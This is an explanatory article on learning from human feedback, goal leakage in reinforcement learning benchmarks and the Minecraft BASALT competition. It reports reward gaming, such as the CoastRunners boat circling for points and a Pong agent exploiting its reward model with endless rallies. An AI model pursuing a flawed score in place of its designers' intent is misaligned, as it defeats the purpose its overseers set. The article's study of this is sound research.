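# Open worlds such as Minecraft as tests of learning from human feedback

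## Learning from human feedback and how it is tested

Learning from human feedback (LfHF) is a group of machine learning methods that train a system on information people give about what they want. This information may be a recording of someone doing the task, a choice between two attempts, a correction or an instruction in words. It replaces a hand-written scoring program. Chatbots are the best-known product of these methods. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described one version of LfHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. Much of the earlier research used simple video games and simulated robots, and doubts about those tests led some researchers to Minecraft.

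### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game or a physics simulator. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and outputs an action, and the environment changes in response. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the numbers inside that network.

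A trajectory is the step-by-step record of a run. OpenAI's introductory guide, *Part 1*, also calls this an "episode", but that word usually implies a beginning and an end. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), an episode starts from an initial state and stops at a terminal state or at a limit on the number of steps. In many games the terminal state is the player's death.

A reward function is a program that assigns a number to what happens at each step. Training adjusts the policy to make the total over an episode as large as possible. A programmer who wants an agent to win at Pong, the table-tennis video game, can define the task entirely through the reward function, by awarding a point for each ball that gets past the opponent and deducting one for each miss.

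Training an agent on the game's score works for Pong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the standard account of a case where it did not work. Most people would take the aim of the boat racing game CoastRunners to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race. Its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players.

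By the reward function's standard, this was excellent play. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, attribute the fault to training that treats the reward function as the definition of the best behaviour in every situation, when it is really a possibly flawed piece of evidence about what the designer wants. A programmer could patch CoastRunners with a bonus for crossing the finish line, but other tasks are harder to write a reward for. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear what that function should be.

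### Kinds of feedback

Researchers in this field use "feedback" more broadly than in ordinary speech, to mean any information about the designer's intent, including information people provide before the agent has done anything.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the main kinds of feedback with a robot that must cross a small grid with a rug in the way. A person can demonstrate the whole route, compare two routes and pick one, correct the robot by pushing it off its path partway through, or tell it to keep off the rug. Even switching the robot off is informative, since the person could have let it carry on. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) classifies feedback differently, using six types that include numerical ratings.

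Jeon and colleagues propose treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone comparing two routes chooses between those two, while someone demonstrating a route implicitly chooses from every route they could have shown. A choice is evidence only about how the options differ. In the rug example, both of the compared routes end at the goal, so the person's choice is evidence about the rug but not about whether the robot should reach the goal. The demonstration is evidence about both, because the demonstrator went all the way to the goal when they could have stopped short.

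The richer reading requires the learning algorithm to assume what options the demonstrator had, because nobody wrote them down. A wrong assumption leads to wrong conclusions about what the person wanted. Language needs a further step. A reward function can score behaviour but not a sentence, so the algorithm must first map an instruction such as "keep off the rug" to the set of routes that satisfy it.

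### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning (BC), which trains an agent to copy recorded human actions. A person performs the task while software records each observation with the action the person took. A network then learns to predict the action from the observation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a photograph. When the agent runs, it takes the action the network predicts from the current observation. The method uses no reward function or trial and error.

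One weakness of training an agent to copy recorded demonstrations is that errors compound, as Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. A small mistake puts the agent in a situation slightly different from any the demonstrators encountered. The recordings are a poorer guide there, so the agent is more likely to make another mistake and drift further away.

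Another weakness is that plain BC gives each recorded action the same weight, even though success at a task may depend on one of them. Shah and colleagues trained a BC agent to create a waterfall in Minecraft and take a picture of it. In their proposal, they report that the agent learned to go near waterfalls but typically did not create any. This is probably because the human players in the recordings spent most of their time walking and looking around, and only a tiny fraction of their actions were placing water, the one action that makes a waterfall.

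BC also requires a person who can do the task. That rules out tasks such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

### Reward modelling

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither perform nor define. Reward modelling makes use of this. People judge the agent's behaviour, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well with the reward model. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, popularised the version that most later work builds on. It runs three processes side by side:

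1. The agent acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

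The second network is meant to save human time. An agent may need thousands of hours of play, more than people could score. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions.

Comparisons are not yet numbers, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The bridge is a formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

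R(A) is the total reward of clip A, and exp is the exponential function. The parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the clip with the higher reward. Suppose R(A) = 2, R(B) = 1 and β = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability that the person picks clip A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. With β = 3, the probability rises to about 0.95. With β = 0, the person chooses at random, so the probability is 0.5 whatever the rewards are.

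Training reverses this calculation, starting from the observed choices and looking for rewards that make them probable. If people preferred A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons and β is 1, the best fit gives A a reward about one unit higher than B's. The rewards could be 2 and 1 or 102 and 101, because only the difference between them affects the probability.

Christiano and colleagues in effect set β to 1. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, so the model never predicts a preference with more than 95 percent confidence. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on a similar idea. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the formula to comparisons and a related β model to demonstrations.

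In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. But a reward model only approximates people's judgements, and an agent can exploit its errors much as the CoastRunners agent exploited the score. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

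### The hidden-reward test

People can judge the backflip only by watching the video and deciding whether it looks right. To get a numerical score, researchers usually use a reinforcement learning benchmark that already has a reward function. Two popular choices are Atari, a collection of old console games, and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple robots learn to run, hop or balance. The researchers hide the reward from the agent, train it on human feedback alone, and then use the hidden reward to score what it has learned. The target is the score of a second agent trained on the true reward.

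Christiano and colleagues ran this test on eight MuJoCo tasks and seven Atari games. The human judges were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. On MuJoCo, 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most games, but the Qbert agent failed to get past the first level, perhaps because one- or two-second clips of that game are confusing to judge. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking.

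A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. The agents beat an imitation baseline on seven and reached superhuman scores on two, again without access to the games' rewards.

Researchers can also use the hidden reward to simulate human feedback, which probably helps explain the test's appeal. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Shah and colleagues suggest a more realistic simulation that draws answers from the comparison formula, so that some of them are wrong. Either way, a team can repeatedly test a method that learns from comparisons without paying anyone to watch clips.

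A good score does not by itself show that an agent learned from human feedback. The score measures how well the agent behaves by the game's own standard, and the agent may have learned that behaviour from the environment instead. For example, a game that kills careless players already separates some good play from bad before any person gives feedback.

### Minecraft and BASALT

Shah and colleagues responded by choosing a different kind of environment, the video game Minecraft. Its landscape is made of cubic blocks of earth, stone, wood and other materials, and the player normally sees it through a character's eyes. Players can dig up most blocks and place them elsewhere. They combine materials into tools, and better tools give access to rarer materials such as diamond. The game generates each world, with its own plains, mountains, caves and villages, from a number called a seed. Players have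 no required goal and can choose their own, such as building a castle or keeping sheep.

An agent can play Minecraft through much the same controls as a person. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the agent receives the game's picture as pixels and must respond with key presses and mouse movements, including to steer a cursor through the menus for making tools. The game advances 20 times a second, so a player who takes six and a half minutes to build a house, about the average in the paper's recordings, produces nearly 8,000 actions in a row.

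The MineRL Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks (BASALT) began as a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference. Rohin Shah was the lead organiser, and the proposal gives the motive as "frustration at the lack of good benchmarks for preference learning algorithms". The other organisers came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland, and AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests. CHAI announced the start in July 2021 in *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches*. Entrants received four tasks, each with a short description in English and no reward function, not even a hidden one. To score the agents, people who had read the description watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the one that had done the task better. *Retrospective on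 the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 300 participants registered and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. A second competition followed in 2022, and in 2023 Milani and colleagues released its human judgements, together with a large set of demonstrations, as a fixed benchmark.

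## How an environment can give away its goal

Goal leakage is information about the intended task that reaches an agent through the environment rather than through human feedback. It makes a high score on the hidden-reward test hard to interpret. Researchers can check for leakage by training a baseline agent in the same environment without giving it feedback or any other information about the goal. If that agent scores well, the environment is revealing part of the goal.

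Shah and colleagues avoid Atari and MuJoCo partly because these environments can give away their goals. Researchers often design such benchmarks to be hard for reinforcement learning, but that does not make them good tests of learning from feedback. The proposal cites two results from 2018 as support, one on curiosity in Atari and one on a constant reward in Hopper. Later work found a similar fault in recorded datasets.

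### Episodes that end on failure

Many environments end the episode when something goes wrong, such as when Hopper falls over or an Atari player runs out of lives. Suppose an agent gets the same reward c at every step, whatever it does. If every episode lasts T steps, every policy earns cT, so training doesn't favour any of them. If the episode ends at a fall, the total is c times the number of steps before the fall. The agent then maximises its reward by staying up as long as possible if c is positive, and by falling at once if c is negative. Together, the constant reward and the ending rule create a goal, even though the reward contains no information about the task.

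This is a particular problem for reward models because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not their overall level. The level matters a great deal when episodes end on failure, though not when they all have the same length. If the differences are about 1, rewards around 100 make survival worth far more than anything the judges expressed a preference about, and rewards around −100 make an early death the best outcome. Christiano and colleagues set the level by shifting their reward model's output to average zero.

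They also hid the ends of episodes, which they call a "subtle source of supervision". In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty for falling over or otherwise leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn that penalty. In Atari, the game still restarted after a death, but the agent received no signal that a life or an episode had ended. When a program stood in for the human judges, it treated the end of an episode as a penalty in every game except Pong, so the agent learned about dying through the feedback. Ibarz and colleagues took the same precautions in Atari and also blacked out the score, because the agent might infer the reward from it.

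Other Atari researchers used the same information as a training aid, by treating each lost life as the end of an episode. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) points out that, because almost all Atari games give positive rewards, this teaches the agent to avoid losing lives at all costs. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the average score rose much faster with this technique than without it. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, reports that the technique helps in some of the simpler games but hurts in others because the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life. The framework leaves it off by default.

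### A third of expert performance from a constant reward

In Hopper, the ending rule alone can be worth about a third of an expert's score. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this while studying generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method of learning from demonstrations. GAIL trains a network called the discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. For each action, the discriminator outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the action came from the expert. A common version of GAIL then rewards the agent for passing as the expert:

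r = −log(1 − D)

The researchers left the discriminator untrained and fixed its output, D, at 0.5 for every situation and action, so the reward at every step was −log(0.5), or about 0.69. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it scored about 1,000 points on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning. The comparison with behavioural cloning somewhat favours the agent, because the researchers had made the demonstrations harder to learn from by keeping only every twentieth step.

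The explanation lies in how GAIL treats the end of an episode. After a fall the agent receives nothing more, which amounts to a reward of zero for the rest of time. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards slightly less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. An agent that stays up for T steps therefore collects

log 2 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = log 2 × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

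With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 44 for 100 steps upright and about 69 for 1,000. Only staying upright longer increases the total, so the best policy is not to fall. The same would be true of any other positive constant reward.

Hopper's true reward also pays for not falling. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula, which in words is:

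reward per step = 1 while the robot is up + forward speed − 0.001 × (joint torque)²

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still throughout, with little effort, earns 1 point per step, or about 1,000 points in total, which is about what the constant-reward agent scored. The expert's other 2,000 points or so must come from moving forward, since the bonus for staying up cannot exceed 1,000. The agent could have reached its score another way, such as by hopping forward for a while and then falling, but standing still is enough to explain the result.

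Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that it is hard to attribute an agent's performance to the reward GAIL has learned, because reinforcement learning can often solve the task with any strictly positive reward.

The same bias can work against the goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that an agent that earns something at every step may circle and never finish its task. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task with two positions and a goal. The expert moves from position 1 to position 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes back to position 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for each move from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and nothing for the step back, which the expert never took. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the detour earns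 2.44, more than the 1.78 for the expert's route.

The problem appeared in practice with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push it next to another block. An agent trained on the always-positive reward failed completely, despite having 600 recorded human demonstrations. That reward builds in a preference for survival, which helps on Hopper because the task there happens to include surviving.

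### Games with one way forward

Hiding the end of an episode does not remove all the information in it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. One network condensed each screen into a list of numbers. Another predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action, and its prediction error was the agent's reward. The agent therefore sought out situations it could not yet predict. The researchers used the game's score only to measure how well the agent played.

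The researchers hid the episode endings because a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in some games, including Breakout. Training treated death as another change of scene, after which the agent could continue to earn rewards. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall. A curious agent keeps the ball in play to see new patterns and scores points as a by-product.

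Many games reward exploration. In Super Mario Bros., the player advances through a series of levels and finds most new things further on. A curiosity-driven agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging challenges to guide players through a game, which would explain why novelty and score so often go together.

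They tested two main ways of condensing the screen. Curious agents beat random play in 75 percent of the Atari games with a network that had learned to work out which action led from one screen to the next, and in 70 percent with a network left at its random starting values. An appendix gives 71 and 67 percent for most of the training period. Random play is a low standard, although in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score.

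Curious agents did not do well in every environment. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play. In Pong, the agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces rather than points. A simulated four-legged robot called Ant learned something like walking, but the task rewards progress along a track, and curiosity did not favour any particular direction.

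### Recordings of mostly good behaviour

A dataset can also give away the goal. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out during training. This is useful for robots, whose mistakes may be expensive or dangerous. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) combines this method with human feedback. People compare clips from the recordings, and a reward model trained on their comparisons assigns a reward to each step. An offline algorithm then trains the policy on the same recordings, using those rewards.

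Before testing this method, the researchers checked whether the usual tasks needed a reward. They took 17 datasets from D4RL, a popular offline benchmark, and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average. They then trained agents with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an algorithm that copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better results. On four of the five Hopper datasets, agents did better with the average reward than with the true one. By the researchers' measure, lacking an informative reward caused a loss of at least 20 percent on only five of the 17 datasets, which they then used for their main tests.

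The algorithm used, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), partly explains why an agent can do well without informative rewards. If every reward is zero, no action looks better than another, and AWR becomes behavioural cloning, which means it copies the recorded actions. Copying is enough if the recordings show an expert. Rewards mattered most on datasets with varied contents, such as recordings of a ball travelling through a maze to randomly chosen places.

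Some agents play much better than the recordings they learned from, which copying cannot explain. Li and colleagues found this on Hopper, using an algorithm called ATAC and medium-quality recordings. On D4RL's scale, where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert, the recorded behaviour scored 44.3 and behavioural cloning scored 53.3. ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with a reward of zero, 92.3 with random rewards, and 91.5 with the true reward multiplied by −1, which should have taught the robot to fall over quickly. The agent trained on this reversed reward stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the recordings.

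Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct", which needs both a cautious algorithm and helpful data. An offline agent cannot test situations that its recordings do not cover, so many offline algorithms assume that the results would be bad. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, and for the experiments with wrong rewards the researchers also deleted the step on which it fell. Falling therefore takes the robot outside the recorded data, where the algorithm expects bad results, and the robot can stay within the data indefinitely only by staying up. In these recordings, the score is also almost proportional to the length of the episode, so behaviour that keeps the robot up tends to do well by the true reward too.

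The effect weakened when the data were less helpful. Episodes of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, last exactly 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, so the length of a recording is no guide to its quality. On middling HalfCheetah recordings, ATAC scored 43.1 with zero reward, about the same as behavioural cloning at 42.2, and 51.2 with the true reward. Hopper also has a dataset that mixes the behaviour of several policies. An agent can stay within such varied data in more ways, and survival alone is a poorer guide to good behaviour. ATAC scored 65.7 on this dataset with zero reward and 101.5 with the true reward.

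Ending an episode on success can also reveal the goal. Li and colleagues tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, which they altered so that episodes ended when the arm reached its goal. Offline algorithms treat such an ending as a state that lasts forever, so reaching the goal becomes the safest outcome. On a task of inserting a peg into a hole, ATAC succeeded 88 percent of the time with zero reward, compared with 82 percent with the true reward and 58 percent for behavioural cloning. In the original version of these tasks, every recording lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, and the researchers say such data would not generally have the same helpful bias.

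The researchers tried up to four settings for each combination of dataset and reward, and kept the one that did best by the true measure of success. This complicates the results because the agents with wrong rewards benefited from some information about the goal. A choice among four settings conveys very little, but a strict feedback-free baseline would fix the settings in advance.

### Measuring the leak

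A simple measure, proposed here and not taken from these papers, puts such results on a common scale:

L = (feedback-free score − random score) / (true-reward score − random score)

L is 0 if the feedback-free agent does no better than random play and 1 if it does as well as an agent trained on the true reward. L is close to one minus the loss that Shin and colleagues used to choose their datasets. Kostrikov and colleagues' Hopper agent scores about 1,000 without feedback, and the expert scores about 3,000. Using Shin and colleagues' random score of 18.3 for Hopper, L is (1,000 − 18.3) / (3,000 − 18.3), or about 0.33.

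| Task | Source | Reward used in place of the true one | Feedback-free score | Random score | True-reward score | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, by trial and error | Kostrikov and colleagues | log 2 at every step | about 1,000 | 18.3 | about 3,000 | 0.33 |
| Hopper, middling recordings (AWR) | Shin and colleagues | dataset average | 1,192.8 | 18.3 | 1,152.1 | 1.04 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings (AWR) | Shin and colleagues | dataset average | −49.4 | −285.8 | 11.0 | 0.80 |
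| Small maze (AWR) | Shin and colleagues | dataset average | 56.5 | 49.5 | 104.4 | 0.13 |
| Medium maze (AWR) | Shin and colleagues | dataset average | 30.5 | 44.8 | 134.6 | −0.16 |
| Hopper, mixed recordings (ATAC) | Li and colleagues | zero | 65.7 | 0 | 101.5 | 0.65 |
| Hopper, mixed recordings (CQL) | Li and colleagues | zero | 1.9 | 0 | 79.7 | 0.02 |

Similar scores can mean different things depending on the baseline. Shin and colleagues trained agents on simulated comparisons and reported scores on a scale where random play is 0 and training on the true reward is 100. With their best method of choosing which clips to compare, the agents scored 93.6 on Hopper with middling recordings and 93.5 on the small maze. An agent that receives the average reward at every step scores about 104 on Hopper and 13 on the maze, so only the maze result is good evidence that the comparisons taught the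 agent anything.

A further study collected comparisons from six people in the medium maze, where L is negative. Training on these comparisons gave a score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. Most of that score must have come from the feedback, since agents without an informative reward did worse than random play.

One weakness of L is that it does not show which part of a task leaked. On Hopper, a robot that only stands still would have an L of 0.33, which could be misread as a third of the ability to run. If the score measured distance covered, that robot's L would be about 0.

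L also depends on which feedback-free agent is used. The last two rows of the table use the same recordings and the same zero reward, but one algorithm gives an L of 0.65, while CQL, another widely used offline method, gives 0.02. So a low L shows only that one agent failed to benefit from a leak.

A curiosity baseline can also miss a leak, because irrelevant novelty can distract the agent. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change its channel at random, the unpredictable pictures drastically slowed the agent's progress towards the goal. It is safer to run several baselines, such as a constant positive reward, a constant negative reward and curiosity, and report the highest L. Li and colleagues instead measure how helpful a dataset is by using the worst result from zero, random and negated rewards. That suits their question of whether an agent would do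 well with any reward at all, but it can miss a leak that helps only one kind of agent.

The ratio L becomes erratic when the true reward barely helps. On recordings of random Hopper behaviour, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero reward. That gives an L of about 4, mostly because training on the true reward went so badly.

Subtracting L from an agent's score also doesn't reveal how much the feedback contributed. If L is 0.33 and an agent trained on comparisons reaches 0.90 on the same scale, the agent may have learned everything from the comparisons, including how to stay upright, but the experiment can only show that they helped with the remaining 0.57.

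### Evidence that people leave behind

Some information in an environment is legitimate evidence of what people want. Someone who walks into a tidy room can infer that its owner likes it tidy, because rooms do not stay tidy by themselves. Rohin Shah and others developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Nobody has told it to protect the vase, but people have been moving around the room and the vase is still intact, so they have probably taken care to avoid it. The BASALT proposal by Shah and colleagues lists the state of the world as a form of feedback, alongside demonstrations and comparisons.

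One way to tell evidence of what people want from leakage is to ask whether the environment would look different if the people in it wanted something else. A tidy room would probably be messier if its owner did not care about tidiness. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, whether the person giving feedback wants it to run, stand still or lie down. The rule reflects what the benchmark's programmers wanted, so an agent that benefits from it learns nothing from it about that person.

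Commercial games are a less clear case. People designed Breakout with a purpose, and an agent could reasonably infer from the design that players are meant to break bricks. But an agent that seeks surprise makes no such inference, and would play the same way for someone who wanted it to lose. The game's design is a leak if the experiment tests how well agents learn from comparisons, but legitimate evidence if it tests how well they infer purposes from their surroundings.

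Recordings can also give away the goal. Those made to show an agent what to do are demonstrations, and therefore feedback. If researchers treat recordings as neutral experience and credit the result to comparisons collected later, any good behaviour in the recordings leaks information about the goal.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing goals that the environment does not favour. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to stay level with other cars in the driving game Enduro, although the game rewards overtaking them. The agent kept almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode. A preference for survival or novelty would not obviously lead to that behaviour.

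A stronger check is to train agents for opposite goals in the same environment. Shin and colleagues did this with CartPole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random behaviour, each 200 steps long, and used them to train one agent to swing the pole clockwise and another to swing it anticlockwise. In the recordings, the pole swung in each direction, with the cart in view, for just over 70 steps per episode. The clockwise agent raised this to 128 steps and the anticlockwise agent to 190. A third agent learned to balance the pole for 111 steps, up from 23. All three agents had the same environment and data, so the differences between them had to come from the feedback. Minecraft offers a much larger range of goals within a single world.

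## Why an open world should give away less, and where it still does

Shah and colleagues expected Minecraft to leak less than Atari and MuJoCo because its players pursue so many different goals. Their proposal spends only a few sentences on this argument. Spelled out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Where many goals are compatible with competent play, the environment alone cannot show an agent which one people want.
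2. Minecraft is such an environment.
3. So an agent's success at a task in Minecraft reflects what people told it.

The organisers soon treated the conclusion as a property of the benchmark. CHAI's announcement described tasks whose goal "must be communicated through demonstrations, preferences, or some other form of human feedback". In BEDD, Milani and colleagues say most other benchmarks lack this property.

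Arithmetic gives the first premise some support. Suppose an episode can satisfy at most one of N goals, and an agent does not know which goal it has been given. Its success rates on the N goals cannot add up to more than 100 percent, so they average at most 1/N. If Pong has two goals, winning and losing, the agent can average up to 50 percent. With 20 goals, it can average at most 5 percent.

But this limit applies to the average, and a benchmark uses particular goals. An agent that wanders about could fail at 19 goals and succeed every time at the twentieth. If the benchmark happens to use the twentieth, it gives its goal away completely. Many goals in Minecraft also overlap, so the limit does not strictly hold. A player searching for iron, for example, will probably find a cave without having that as a goal. The number of possible goals is therefore only a rough guide to leakage. How often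 an agent that doesn't know the goal would still achieve it matters more.

### Two criteria for a task

Rohin Shah, who edits the research digest *Alignment Newsletter*, gives two criteria there for a realistic task: it should be hard to write a reward function for, and there should be many other goals the agent could have pursued in the same environment.

An open world and a hard-to-write reward do not always occur together. MineRL's *General Information*, part of the documentation for the software that connects agents to Minecraft, describes a task in which the agent starts in a forest with an axe and earns one point for each log it collects. The world is as open as in BASALT, but the reward takes one line to write. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task whose reward was hard to write but whose world contained little else to do.

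People have to judge the results, because a task whose reward is hard to write is also hard to score automatically. If the organisers had a program that could reliably tell good waterfalls from bad ones, a participant could run a similar program on every training attempt and use its output as the reward.

The organisers could have avoided this by writing a scoring program that reads the game's internal records, such as the type of every nearby block, and forbidding participants to read those records. When a newsletter reader suggested scoring parts of the tasks automatically, Shah acknowledged this possibility and said the organisers had considered it but had not thought of tasks they liked as much.

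Without an automatic score, it is also much harder for researchers to choose an algorithm's settings by the true reward, as Li and colleagues did. Shah suspects that this practice has made methods for learning from feedback look better than they are.

Human judges should also be harder to satisfy by accident than a formula is. Standing still earns a respectable score on Hopper, but Shah expects that a person asked whether the robot is moving quickly would give it a very low score. Human judgment makes the final score more meaningful, but the environment can still help the agent, because a judge who sees an agent standing in a cave cannot tell whether it was looking for one.

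### The four tasks

The four tasks had the same names and aims in both competitions, but some details changed. The table describes the 2022 versions. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the instructions that participants saw, and MineRL lists the exact equipment.

| Task | Starting place | Equipment | What the agent must do | Time limit |
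|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | None | Get inside a cave without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes (3,600 steps) |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep mountains | A water bucket, 20 cobblestones, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Village | 64 fences, 64 fence gates, a carrot, wheat and wheat seeds | Build a pen with a gate next to a house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, with no other kinds and no harm to the village | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) |
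| BuildVillageHouse | Village in a random type of landscape | A stone axe, a stone pickaxe and 64 each of 28 materials | Build a house in the village's style and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then give a tour of it | 12 minutes (14,400 steps) |

An episode ends when the agent ends it or time runs out. In 2021 the agent ended it by throwing a snowball. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, the main page of that year's competition, says every agent carried one. In 2022 the agent pressed the Escape key instead. Minecraft has no camera, so in the waterfall task the "photograph" was whatever the agent could see when it threw the snowball or pressed the key.

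For 2021, the proposal and AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall* list two water buckets, while MineRL's documentation lists one. The difference hardly matters for the task, because one bucket is enough for a large waterfall.

### The rules

The proposal called its approach "no-holds-barred". Participants could use any method and any extra human feedback, within limits on computing and on feedback during training. They could not take information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the organisers' interface supplied. AIcrowd's page lists two examples of forbidden information, the distance to a tree and the blocks in a full circle around the player. A robot in the real world would have to work these out from what it sees.

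The ban covered training as well as the finished agent. For example, a team could not train an agent with a reward based on the simulator's records of whether the agent was in a village, even if the finished agent used only the picture. It also could not use the simulator to produce thousands of labelled pictures of trees and train a tree detector on them. Rohin Shah confirmed this when a reader of the launch announcement asked. People could label pictures by hand.

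The restriction to pixels became strict over time. In 2021, MineRL's environments gave agents a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of each item they carried. The baseline agents ignored the counts, but participants could use them. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced a new version of the simulator that gave agents the same kind of view and controls as a human player. BEDD's guidelines for later research allow only pixels.

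Hand-written solutions were always legal. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* explicitly allows fixed rules for moving the player around and computer vision for detecting objects.

### How open the tasks were

Minecraft as a whole is open. Shah and colleagues point out in their retrospective that its rules let players combine simple tasks into larger ones. But a BASALT agent worked in only a small part of the game, with a starting place, equipment and a time limit that the organisers had chosen for one task.

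In 2021, much of what people do in Minecraft was unavailable to BASALT agents. MineRL's list of actions for the BASALT tasks includes moving, jumping, turning the camera, attacking, choosing an item to hold and using it. It has no action for crafting, although the same software offered one in its diamond-collecting tasks. So a BASALT agent could not make better tools or progress to mining diamonds. In the cave, waterfall and pen tasks, the agent could choose to hold any of 11 named items, each of which had a use in at least one of those tasks. The 2022 simulator made crafting possible again, through the inventory screen.

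**Finding a cave.** An agent that wanders can end up in a cave without looking for one. Human demonstrators in BEDD took 60 seconds on average, and one found a cave and ended the episode in under three. They knew what they were looking for, so these times don't show how often a wandering agent would find one. Still, an agent rewarded for seeing new things would have an incentive to enter caves, much as Burda and colleagues' curious agents had an incentive to advance through Super Mario Bros.

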